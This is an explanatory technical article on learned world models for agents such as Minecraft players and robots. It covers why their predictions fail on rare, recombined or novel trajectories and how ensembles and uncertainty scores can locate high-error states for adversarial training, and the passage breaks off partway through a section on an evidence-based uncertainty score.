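# Learned world models on out-of-distribution trajectories, and adversarial training on their highest-error states

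## What is a learned world model, and when is a trajectory out of distribution?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent, such as a robot, a car or a video game character, will observe next, given its past observations and the action it takes. A game engine does a similar job using rules that programmers wrote, but a world model has to learn the regularities of its environment from recordings. World models tend to predict common situations well and unfamiliar ones badly, and some researchers now search for the worst failures and train on them. How well this training works depends partly on what "unfamiliar" means, and the word covers at least three different situations.

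Many world models do not predict pictures directly. An encoder $E$ first compresses the observation $o_t$ at time $t$ into a latent state $z_t = E(o_t)$, a much shorter numerical code. The model proper then predicts the next code:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = f_\theta(z_{1:t},\, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $z_{1:t}$ are the latent states up to step $t$, $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and the hat marks a prediction. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define a world model more broadly. Under their definition, the model may predict pixels, object positions or forces, may give a probability distribution over many future steps, and may also predict rewards. Decoding the prediction into an image is optional.

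### From one Minecraft frame to the next

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Suppose a player facing a half-built wall clicks to add a block of planks. The encoder turns the current image into 256 short vectors of numbers. The dynamics model, $f_\theta$ in the formula, takes these vectors, the vectors for earlier frames (its window holds 192), and the mouse and keyboard input for each frame. It predicts the vectors for the next frame. The decoder turns those into an image, which shows the wall with one more block if the prediction is right. The cycle repeats with each new player input, about 20 times a second.

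No part of the model stores a map or an inventory. The 192 frames cover 9.6 seconds of play, so the model has to guess at anything that left the screen earlier.

### What people use world models for

Planning is the oldest use; *LaLa-World* (2026) cites work from 1991 onwards. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, set the problem up as follows. Encode the present observation and a picture of the goal, try out a sequence of $H$ actions inside the model, and look for the sequence whose final predicted latent state lies nearest to the goal's:

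$$\min_{a_{1:H}} \|\hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}}\|_2^2$$

Some planners sample many random action sequences and refine the best ones, often with the cross-entropy method. Others adjust the actions by gradient descent, which is possible because the model is differentiable. Neither method needs the decoder. The agent usually carries out only the first few actions before it plans again, because prediction errors grow the further ahead the model predicts.

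A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to an agent's possible actions in each situation. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, making actions more probable when high reward follows them. The trials can take place inside the world model, which researchers call training in imagination. Dreamer 4's policy learned this way from the fixed recordings, with no practice in the game itself. In real Minecraft, it obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that started from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated the same recordings obtained the pickaxe in 11%.

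World models can also replace the real environment for testing policies, which avoids the need for physical robots, space and supervisors. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot policies inside a video world model, had the language model GPT-4o score the 4,186 resulting videos, and compared the scores with a leaderboard from physical robots. The correlation was 0.989, and the evaluation took about 100 GPU-hours. Eight policies is a small sample, but agreement this close is unlikely to be due to chance.

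The last use is interactive video for its own sake. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates a scene from a text description or an image and lets a user move through it and change it live. Google DeepMind says continuous interaction is limited to around a minute, and details drift during a session.

### Diffusion and flow matching

Past frames often don't determine the next one. A pig on the screen may turn left or right, and a network trained with squared error to give a single answer does best by outputting a blurry average of the two. Diffusion models avoid this by learning to remove noise. During training, the network receives a recorded frame with random noise added and must predict the clean frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps until it reaches one definite image.

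Flow matching is a simple version of this, and most of the video models discussed here use it. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, a method for training a Minecraft world model on its own worst errors, write it as follows. Blend the latent code $z_i$ of frame $i$ with noise $\epsilon_i$ in proportion $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i^{\sigma_i} = (1-\sigma_i)\, z_i + \sigma_i\, \epsilon_i$$

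At $\sigma_i = 0$ the frame is clean and at $\sigma_i = 1$ it is pure noise. As $\sigma_i$ grows, the blend travels in a straight line from $z_i$ to $\epsilon_i$, so its direction of travel is always $\epsilon_i - z_i$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the noise level and the actions $c$, and the loss penalises any error in the direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left\| v_\theta(z_i^{\sigma_i}, \sigma_i, c) - (\epsilon_i - z_i) \right\|_2^2$$

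Generation runs the line backwards, from noise to frame. With an exact $v_\theta$ one step would be enough, since $\epsilon_i - (\epsilon_i - z_i) = z_i$. But pure noise contains no trace of the frame, so the network's best first answer is an average over all the frames that could come next. A small step along that average gives a blend with some structure in it, which allows a more specific answer at the next step, and so on down to $\sigma_i = 0$. Typical diffusion models take 64 or more steps per frame. Dreamer 4 takes four, because its training includes an extra term for long steps. (Its network also outputs the clean code instead of the direction. One converts into the other by algebra, but Hafner and colleagues found that predicting directions left small errors that piled up over long videos.)

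The noise level has an index $i$ because each frame gets its own. In this scheme, called diffusion forcing, one network handles both history frames, which get little noise, and frames to be predicted, which get a lot.

Models that predict compact latent states for planning often do none of this. The model in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments predicts a single next latent state and is trained to minimise the squared distance between that prediction and the true next latent state.

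### True histories in training, the model's own output in use

Both families learn from recorded histories. In symbols, Agrawal and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| f_\theta(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \|_2^2$$

where $o_t$ comes from the recording, no matter what the network predicted one step earlier. The usual name for this is teacher forcing. In use, there is no recording. The model computes $\hat z_2$ from the true $z_1$, and after that

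$$\hat z_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

so that every prediction becomes the input to the next. Such a chain is a rollout. The PROWL model works in chunks of 12 video frames, or 0.6 seconds, so a rollout of 10.8 seconds takes 18 passes, and from the second pass on the input includes the model's own output.

*Sparse Forcing* (2026) calls this mismatch by its standard name, exposure bias. Jeon and colleagues measured its effect on videos of a robot arm pushing objects. For a model trained with teacher forcing, the perceptual distance between predicted and true frames (LPIPS, where lower is better) rose from 0.055 within the length of the training clips to 0.106 beyond it.

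Training a model on its own output gives it practice with imperfect input, but leaves it without a recorded correct answer to learn from. A recording shows what an action did in the true state, not what it would have done in the slightly wrong state that the model produced. Jeon and colleagues found that models trained this way made plausible videos that followed the actions less faithfully. Diffusion forcing is a compromise that adds noise to the recorded history. *LIVE* (2026) explains that this noise gives the network practice with imperfect input while the actions and outcomes stay true.

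### Three kinds of unfamiliar trajectory

A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one stretch of interaction. It is out of distribution if it is improbable given the training data, but the term doesn't specify in what way it is improbable. The term is also used loosely. Jeon and colleagues, for example, apply it to frames just because they fall beyond the length of the training clips.

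Some trajectories appear in the data but are rare. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) collected 260 episodes for each of 200 training tasks, but episodes ranged from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the 20 largest tasks account for 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest for 0.7%. This imbalance also occurs within a single game. In Pong, rallies fill most of the frames and scoring takes up very few, and one of the failures Hansen and Wang describe is a ball that jumps back into play at the moment of a score.

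Other trajectories recombine familiar parts. Suppose that a Minecraft dataset shows players jumping in forests, jumping in deserts and placing torches in forests, but never placing a torch in a desert. The desert is familiar and so is the torch, but the pair is new. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, state this exactly. Describe a situation by $K$ factors, such as the positions of the agent and of an object, plus an action. Let $\mathcal{Z}_k$ be the set of values that factor $k$ takes anywhere in the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions that occur there, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of full combinations that occur. All the combinations one could assemble from familiar parts form

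$$\mathcal{C}^{\times} = \mathcal{Z}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{Z}_K \times \mathcal{A}$$

A recombined trajectory passes through points of $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$ that lie outside $\mathcal{C}$. Rare trajectories stay inside $\mathcal{C}$, where the data are sparse.

A trajectory can be out of distribution even when each of its parts is familiar. Push-T is a standard test in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues trained a model on those recordings and evaluated it on Avoid-T, where the agent has to steer clear of the block. The model did poorly, even though every position and every movement was familiar. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) uses the game MESSENGER as a benchmark. The game has test levels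 where known characters meet for the first time or take on roles they never had in training. In Minecraft, Güzel and colleagues counted 27 combinations of actions that occurred neither in the human demonstrations nor in the play of their fixed reference policy.

The remaining trajectories contain a value outside $\mathcal{Z}_k$, one that never appears in the data. For example, Minecraft's underworld, the Nether, is full of lava and red blocks that appear nowhere in the ordinary Overworld. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 only on Overworld recordings, it generated poor video from Nether starting frames.

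Their next experiment shows how much the label "out of distribution" depends on the dataset. The training data now included video of the Nether and of a third region, the End, but with the players' actions removed, so the model had actions only for the Overworld. On the same regions as before, action-conditioned prediction now recovered 76% to 80% (depending on the image metric) of the gain that a model with all the actions showed over a model with none. Adding the unlabelled video had changed the Nether from absent to recombined, because the training data now contained both its scenery and the controls, though never together.

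Whether a state is new or a recombination of familiar parts also depends on how one divides the world into factors. Hansen and Wang describe an unseen maze that the encoder and decoder reconstruct with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of another maze from training. The unseen maze is absent from the data if the layout is a single factor, but it is a recombination if each cell is a factor that can be wall or floor. The data don't determine which description is correct.

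It is also hard to distinguish rare from absent, because continuous positions almost never repeat exactly. Nam and colleagues estimate the density of the training data and set the cutoff at its lowest 1%. For each factor, they count a test task as familiar if at least 95% of its samples are above the cutoff and it passes two further checks, on range and distance from the mean. These conventions are sensible, but a different cutoff would reclassify some trajectories.

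### Why agents end up in unfamiliar states

The recorded action in each state reflects the habits of whoever was playing, and other users of the model have different habits. Hafner and colleagues had a player attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft world models. The player could complete 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model, and 14 in Dreamer 4. In building tasks, the player would place a few blocks and Oasis would fill in large structures that the player never built, apparently continuing what recorded builders usually did. A similar problem arises when testing a policy in a world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

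Planners make this worse because they search for the plan with the best predicted outcome. If a model is roughly right about 999 candidate plans and far too optimistic about one, the planner will pick that one. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, describes this as a weakness that planning shares with training in imagination, because any optimisation against the model tends to exploit its errors in regions that the training data did not cover.

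The strength of this pull seems to depend on the search method. Agrawal and colleagues compared the model's predicted distance to the goal with the true distance after executing the plan in a simulator. In a maze task, the gap grew steadily as gradient descent refined the actions, while the cross-entropy method produced almost no gap. That result may not hold for other planners. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) executed the current plan after every round of the search, for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the search found plans that worked and then replaced them with plans that scored better in the model but failed when executed, often enough that the planner needed repair. The seven included both types of planner and all three world models tested.

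Reinforcement learning in imagination exerts the same pull more gradually. Its purpose is to move the policy beyond what the recordings show, and its reward comes from the model. Dreamer 4 therefore adds a penalty for straying too far from a frozen policy that imitates the recorded players. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

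$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and large when $p$ favours actions that $q$ almost never takes. Güzel and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to a policy with the opposite goal, which earns reward for leading the world model into error. The penalty keeps this policy close to a reference policy that learned from videos of people playing Minecraft.

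## Why do world models fail on rare and shifted trajectories?

Planning and reinforcement learning lead agents into states that are rare or absent in the training data. World models are unreliable there for four reasons. The training loss gives rare states little weight. The encoder and decoder can turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one before any prediction starts. The dynamics model can ignore the action and predict whatever usually happened next. In a rollout, each error becomes part of the next step's input.

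### The loss is an average over the recordings

Suppose that 0.1% of the frames in a Minecraft dataset show sand falling because a player dug out the block beneath it. The model's error is 1.0 on those frames and 0.01 on all others. The average loss is

$$0.001 \times 1.0 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0010 + 0.0100 = 0.0110$$

Falling sand is rare, so it accounts for only about 9% of the loss, even though the model's error on it is a hundred times higher than on anything else. Cutting the error on ordinary frames by a tenth would lower the loss as much as predicting the sand perfectly.

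If a planner uses the same model for a task that involves digging in a desert, and sand falls in 20% of the frames, the average error rises to $0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.208$, about 19 times higher. A test on held-out recordings from the same players would not reveal this increase, because falling sand is just as rare in those recordings.

A large error partly makes up for a transition's rarity, since 0.1% of the frames supply 9% of the loss. If the transition makes up only 0.01% of the frames, its share of the loss falls to 1%, and if it never occurs in the data, its share is zero however wrong the model is. Longer training can therefore reduce the error on a rare transition, but the model's predictions for an absent one depend entirely on what it learned from other transitions.

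*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a thought experiment. An agent can take one route to a region that gives a reward of 1 at every step, or another to a region where every action loses reward. The policy that collected the data almost never took the losing route, so the model's errors about that region barely affect the loss, and it wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there. The best policy inside the model then takes the losing route every time. This failure needs only a rare action and a model that overestimates its reward.

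### Why the denoising direction is wrong where data are sparse

Diffusion models have a version of the same problem at each denoising step. At noise level $\sigma$, the network's best answer is the average direction over every pair of frame $z$ and noise $\epsilon$ that could have produced the blend $x$:

$$v^*(x,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon - z \mid x] = -\frac{x + \sigma\, s_\sigma(x)}{1-\sigma}, \qquad s_\sigma(x) = \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x)$$

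Here $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy training frames, and $s_\sigma$, called the score, points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. The network needs a good estimate of the density's slope at $x$ to get this direction right.

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows how estimates of the score, the gradient of the log density, fail where data is scarce. Song and Ermon trained a network to estimate the score from points in two round clusters in a plane, one with a fifth of the points and the other with four fifths. The estimate was reliable only near the cluster centres, because the loss is an expectation over the data and the wide gap between the clusters held almost no points to correct the network's errors. They addressed this by adding noise of many strengths, since strong noise scatters points across the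 gap. Modern diffusion models still train on many noise levels.

Noisy copies of the training data cover less of the space than one might expect. A random noise vector with many dimensions has nearly the same length every time. With 4,096 numbers, the size of an encoded frame in some world models, the length almost always falls between 62 and 66. The noisy copies of a training image at a given noise level therefore lie on a thin shell around it. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* that for most noise levels the shells of different images do not overlap. Inside a shell, the correct denoising direction points back to the image at its center, and a large image model had learned this so well that it usually restored the training image exactly. When the model generated new images from pure noise, its path left the shells after a few steps, and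 from then on it was predicting directions at points where it had received almost no training.

Diffusion models extrapolate all the time, and this also lets them produce new images instead of copies, so extrapolation alone cannot explain the failures. Rare states probably have few training examples nearby to constrain the extrapolation, although applying this to world models is an inference, because Song and colleagues worked mainly with still images. World models also lack examples of some actions, and noise does not supply them. Noise spreads out the frames, but in the loss above the actions enter the network exactly as recorded, so adding noise to the frames never produces an example of a key that nobody pressed.

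### Unfamiliar scenes become familiar ones

Much of the evidence on the other mechanisms comes from Hansen and Wang, who built a dataset, MMBench2, that let them control what their model had seen. It contains 65,600 episodes, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and Atari games. Each frame comes with its true action and reward, and the simulators are available for new tests. The episodes deliberately mix expert policies, experts with added noise or reversed actions, random actions, no action, and people playing with a keyboard.

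Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, following the design of Dreamer 4, and kept ten newly designed tasks out of training. The tokenizer (the encoder and decoder) has 100 million parameters, and the dynamics model with its small added parts has 250 million. They studied hallucinations, meaning output that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. They distinguish three types by the part of the process that fails: perceptual hallucination in the tokenizer, action marginalisation in the dynamics model, and scene divergence over a multi-step rollout.

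Perceptual hallucination results from compression. The tokenizer reduces an image of about 150,000 numbers to 4,096, using a learned code that is good enough for the scenes in its training data. It reconstructs any other scene as the nearest one the code can express, which is why the unseen maze described earlier was reconstructed with the walls of another maze. The dynamics model may then predict the agent's movement correctly, but through the wrong maze.

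Hansen and Wang measured reconstruction by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold smaller squared error. Their tokenizer scored 38.3 dB on ten tasks from the training set and 17.3 dB on the ten unseen tasks, so its squared error was roughly a hundred times larger on the unseen tasks. The best ready-made tokenizer they tried, from the video model Wan 2.1, scored 36.5 dB and 36.6 dB on the same two groups. It was trained on several orders of magnitude more data, so the failure of Hansen and Wang's tokenizer seems to come from narrow training data and not from compression itself.

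A better dynamics model does not make up for a bad tokenizer. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the dynamics model alone on random play from the unseen tasks, and its rollouts were still 11.3 dB worse than repeating the last frame. When they fine-tuned the tokenizer too, the rollouts were 2.7 dB better than repeating the last frame. Güzel and colleagues keep their encoder and decoder frozen throughout, so their adversarial training cannot repair tokenizer errors.

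### The action stops mattering

A dynamics model receives the action as an input, but the loss does not force the network to use it. If the history already shows what the recorded player was about to do, the network can predict the next frame almost as well without the action. A model that ignores the action predicts

$$\hat p(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one and $\pi$ the recorded player's policy. This is an average over possible futures, weighted by how often the player chose each action. A diffusion model draws one future from this mixture, usually what players did most often, which fits the way Oasis filled in buildings that its user had not built.

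Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a model's prediction error falls when it is given the action instead of having to average over the possible actions. They prove that this reduction cannot exceed the conditional mutual information $I(A; S' \mid S)$, which is how much the next state reveals about the action beyond what the current state already reveals.

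Suppose a player at a fork can go left or right, with visibly different results. If the recorded players go each way half the time, the mutual information between action and result is 1 bit. If they are experts who go left 99% of the time, it is 0.08 bits, and ignoring the action barely increases the network's training loss.

The theorem compares the gain and the mutual information on the same states and mix of actions. It explains why training on expert recordings does little to make the network use the action, but it does not prove that the model will respond wrongly to an unusual action, because the network might apply what it learned in other states.

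Bateman and colleagues' experiments suggest that, at least in the block-pushing task Push-T, a world model transfers little of what it learns from expert episodes to other policies' trajectories. They scored from 0 to 1 how accurately the model's predicted frames placed the pusher over 33 steps under a weak policy. A model trained on 3,000 expert episodes scored 0.267, and one trained on 300,000 scored 0.275. Training on the 3,000 expert episodes plus 500 that an algorithm had gathered to show new consequences of actions raised the score to 0.485. On rollouts of a policy that pushes the block away from the target, the hundredfold increase in expert data helped slightly more, raising the score from 0.297 to 0.332.

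Hansen and Wang test for the same failure by shuffling the actions among the examples in a batch, which should raise the model's one-step error if it uses the actions. They count the actions as ignored when the error rises by less than 10%. It rose by an average of 59% on the ten tasks from the training set, but only 12% on the ten unseen tasks. The bad tokenizer cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning only the dynamics model on random play brought the rise to 73% while the reconstructions stayed poor.

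### Errors grow along a rollout

Suppose that every step of a rollout adds an error of 0.02 and multiplies the error it inherits by a growth factor $g$:

$$e_k = 0.02 + g\, e_{k-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

After 18 steps, the length of PROWL's 10.8-second rollouts, the error is 0.36 if $g = 1$ and about 0.91 if $g = 1.1$. If $g = 0.9$, the error levels off and never exceeds 0.2.

| Growth factor | 6 steps | 18 steps | 36 steps |
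|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 5.98 |

A rare state adds one large error to this process. With $g = 1.1$, an error of 0.5 at step 5 grows to about 1.7 by step 18, while the same error at step 17 grows only to 0.55. As the rollout drifts, its frames look less like the recordings, so the error added at each step will probably not stay at 0.02.

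Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TriTD*, derive a bound of the same form for models that generate video in chunks:

$$e_c \le \varepsilon + \kappa\, |\sigma_{\text{inf}}(c) - \sigma_{\text{tr}}(c)| + L\, e_{c-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's error given a perfect history, and $L$ measures how strongly the output changes when the history does, so it has the same role as $g$. The middle term, scaled by $\kappa$, accounts for the error from a mismatch between the noise level of chunk $c$'s history in use and in training. The bound limits how large the error can be but does not predict its actual size.

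Other analyses give slower growth. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, bound the KL divergence between generated and real clips, and their bound for a late clip rises in proportion to the number of steps before it. *Clean Forcing* (2026) puts the total error over $K$ chunks on the order of $K^2\varepsilon$. These results are consistent, because if chunk $k$ has an error of $k\varepsilon$, the total over $K$ chunks is about $K^2\varepsilon/2$. Both correspond to a growth factor of 1. Wang and colleagues leave a lower bound on error accumulation to future work, so the theory does not show that the error must grow, but they found that clips from four existing video generators got steadily worse as the videos went on. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) reports that quality deteriorates rapidly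 after tens of generation steps, and that badly affected videos often end in random noise or overexposed frames.

Wang and colleagues trace the error in a long generated video to four sources. Three of them also occur in models that generate a whole video at once: the starting noise does not quite match the noisy data, the learned score is inexact, and the model takes a finite number of denoising steps. Of these three, only the error from the inexact score should shrink with more training data.

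The fourth source is limited memory, since the model has to guess at anything that has left its window. In one Oasis video, the camera turned up to the sky and down again, and the model generated a different scene. Wang and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes this error in a simplified case where the model trains only on short windows. In their Minecraft test, a model that could see 16 past frames failed to reproduce scenes from 48 to 112 frames back, while one that could see 112 frames partly succeeded. However, models that recalled earlier scenes better in their tests also lost image quality faster, plausibly because a network that copies more from old frames copies their errors too.

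### What noise in the history can and cannot do

Diffusion forcing aims to limit the growth of errors by training the network on noisy histories, in which each frame has its own noise level. Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Diffusion Forcing* and describe the noise as a partial mask, with a frame without noise fully visible and a frame of pure noise hidden. Because they draw the noise levels at random, the network trains on past frames with any amount of noise.

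During generation, Chen and colleagues have the network treat its own finished frames as slightly noisy. The network has learned not to rely on fine detail in slightly noisy frames, so it is less likely to copy small flaws into the next frame. This narrows the mismatch in the middle term of Li and colleagues' bound and probably lowers $L$ as well.

Chen and colleagues trained models on Minecraft and on DMLab, a set of 3D mazes. With diffusion forcing, the rollouts stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of the training clips. The same network soon diverged when trained with teacher forcing or with one noise level for the whole clip. This comparison is based on example videos, not a score. They also tested a robot arm that had to swap two pieces of fruit. Its success rate fell only from 80% to 76% when the experimenters put distractions in the camera's view or covered the camera,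 and marked those images as noisy. A baseline that treated the disturbed images as accurate succeeded 48% of the time.

Adding noise to the history in this way is now common, and *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists seven recent systems that do it. The noise reduces drift but does not eliminate it, according to *SurgVista* (2026), a paper on predicting surgical video. *Lyra 2.0* (2026), a paper on generating 3D scenes that users can explore, makes a similar point about giving the model a longer history.

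One reason is that adding random noise to the history during training does not reproduce the model's actual mistakes. A generated frame can be free of noise and still be wrong, for example because a torch has vanished. Some methods therefore corrupt the history with the model's own errors. *Vorch-Director* (2026) stores past prediction errors along with the noise level at which each arose, and reuses them at matching levels. *SurgVista* computes a fresh error for each training example, because stored errors come from other examples or older versions of the model.

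Noise and recycled errors cannot supply missing data, because both methods start from a recorded clip and keep the recorded next frame as the correct answer. Adding noise to a forest clip never produces a torch in a desert or a first view of the Nether. These methods target the error that comes from a flawed history and leave $\varepsilon$, the error with a perfect history, largely unchanged. Hansen and Wang's model used noise in its history and still showed all three types of hallucination, so noise was not enough to prevent them, although this does not show how much it helped.

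### How far does coverage explain the failures?

Hansen and Wang argue that all three types have the same underlying cause: the model has seen too little of some region of states and actions. For four tasks, they mapped how often the recordings visited each position of the agent or object, alongside the tokenizer's error. Errors concentrate where visits are sparse, especially at the edges of the visited region. They measured this error as the change in a predicted code after one round of decoding and encoding, one of their three signals for detecting hallucination, rather than by comparison with the true frame. The edges may also be harder for other reasons, such as collisions with walls, so the maps show an association but do not establish its cause.

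Resampling is better evidence because it changes the weight of the data without changing the data itself. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task, rather than every frame, equally likely to appear. Two of their models had the same amount of extra training and the same rebalanced tokenizer, and differed only in whether the dynamics model also trained on rebalanced data. Rebalancing the dynamics model's data brought modest gains. The shuffling test's error ratio rose by 0.29 over the original model, compared with 0.02 for the other model, and rollouts improved by 0.88 dB, compared with 0.42 dB.

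Rebalancing did not improve the predicted video on the ten unseen tasks. Reconstruction stayed at about 17 dB, and the rollouts remained far worse than repeating the last frame. Extra weight can help with rare examples, but the training data contained none from these tasks. Adding 50 episodes per task raised reconstruction above 34 dB, regardless of who or what collected them.

These results make a good case that poor coverage causes hallucination. They are weaker support for Hansen and Wang's further claim that coverage matters more than architecture, because Hansen and Wang trained a model of only one size. In their data, the number of frames recorded for a task was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would diverge on it. Divergence seems to depend instead on how the recordings are spread over the states and actions within a task, which is much harder to measure. Poor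 coverage also doesn't explain the memory limit that Wang and colleagues proved.

Hansen and Wang ran all 210 of their tasks in simulators. They say it is an open question whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters, or for data from real robots, which have noisy sensors and see only part of their surroundings.

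## How can one find the states where a model's predictions are worst?

The amount of training data for a task is a poor guide to where a model fails, as Hansen and Wang's frame counts showed, so one has to examine the predictions themselves.

### Measuring the error against the true outcome

The exact method is to act and compare. Put the environment in some starting state, execute $H$ actions, and measure how far the model's prediction lies from what happened:

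$$e = d\big(\hat z_{H+1},\, E(o_{H+1})\big)$$

Here $o_{H+1}$ is the observation that arrived and $d$ is a distance, such as the squared difference. Computing this error for recorded trajectories takes almost no work, because the recording contains the outcome. But the worst predictions tend to be in states that few or no recordings contain, and measuring the error in each of those states requires a run in a simulator or a trial in the real world. One grid of starting arrangements for the block-pushing task Push-T has 12,016 entries, so trying each with eight random seeds takes 96,128 runs. At one minute per run, a physical robot would need about 67 days.

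Minecraft can simulate the outcome of any action, so Güzel and colleagues can use the model's true prediction errors. They rank trajectories by a score that combines prediction error, action fidelity and learning progress.

An agent can also compute the true error only after visiting a state, when that state is already in its data, as Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. The same is true of Bayesian surprise, which is the KL divergence between the latent state inferred from a new observation and the one predicted beforehand. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use it to detect faulty sensors, but it also rises when the camera is merely noisy.

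### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task and data, but with different initial weights and a different order of examples. The networks give similar answers where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are sparse, so the spread of their answers measures uncertainty due to limited data and can be computed without knowing the true outcome. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used this spread as a reward for an exploring agent.

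Sekar and colleagues built the idea into a world model, in an agent called Plan2Explore. Five small networks ($K = 5$) each predict the encoding of the next image from the current latent state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. With $\mu_k$ as the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ as their average, the disagreement is

$$D(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mu_k(s_t,a_t) - \bar\mu\big)^2$$

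The agent can compute $D$ for imagined states, so it trains a policy inside the world model to seek out high disagreement before acting in the real environment. It then adds the new data to its training set and repeats. Across 20 simulated control tasks, an agent that had explored this way without rewards performed almost as well as one that had received rewards throughout.

Disagreement also handles randomness better than prediction error does. Suppose that the next code is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The best single prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however much data the agent collects. But all five networks converge on 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero. Sekar and colleagues explain this by showing that $D$ approximates the expected information gain,

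$$\text{gain} = H(h') - H(h' \mid w)$$

where $h'$ is the encoding of the next image after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $w$ stands for the correct weights and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The right-hand side is the total uncertainty minus the part that would remain if one knew the correct weights, which leaves the part that more data can remove.

Ensembles of whole models take a lot of compute, and Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, consider them generally intractable for video models, which typically have billions of parameters. With smaller models, the ensemble members can share most of the network. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) gave one recurrent network five output heads and used their disagreement to cut off training rollouts that had become unreliable. Their model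 of the robot ANYmal-D performed about as well as the baselines with roughly 72% less rollout computation.

A more serious problem appears in long rollouts. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the recurrent latent model used in earlier Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement among five predictors was a good guide to uncertainty about a single step. But rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards latent states that the training data covered well, where disagreement fell even as the rollout moved further from the real environment. By contrast, when ensembles predict a robot's joint positions and speeds directly, bad rollouts become unstable and disagreement rises with the error. Berger and colleagues treat their plots of the drift as observations, not proof. If the drift is common, though, a search for high disagreement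 will miss some of the worst long rollouts.

### Do uncertainty scores find errors or just novelty?

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen uncertainty scores, including ensembles and the entropy of the prediction, across four world models. In one test they opened a sealed door in a maze and checked whether each score was higher in the new room. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random frame from the new room scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. For the model DreamerV3, the AUROC was 0.31 for entropy and 0.21 for an ensemble of separately trained models, which means that both scores were usually lower in the new room than in familiar ones.

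This result is less damning than it looks, because the test measures novelty rather than prediction error. Wen and colleagues also computed the one-step prediction error from the actual frames. It too was lower in the new room for three of the four models, with an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.16. A search for bad one-step predictions would therefore have been right to skip the new room, whose frames were probably easy to predict because its walls are familiar.

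Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a score can find the worst predictions. They imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states, ranked the imagined steps by a score, dropped the fifth that scored worst, and measured how much the average error fell. Dropping the latest steps worked as well as using any score, because errors grow along a rollout. When they compared only steps at the same depth, dropping steps by entropy barely reduced the error on two of three tasks. Using their own score reduced it on all three, by up to 23% on one.

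That score comes from a change to the model's training. For each transition, the network outputs an amount of evidence $S$, and its doubt is

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

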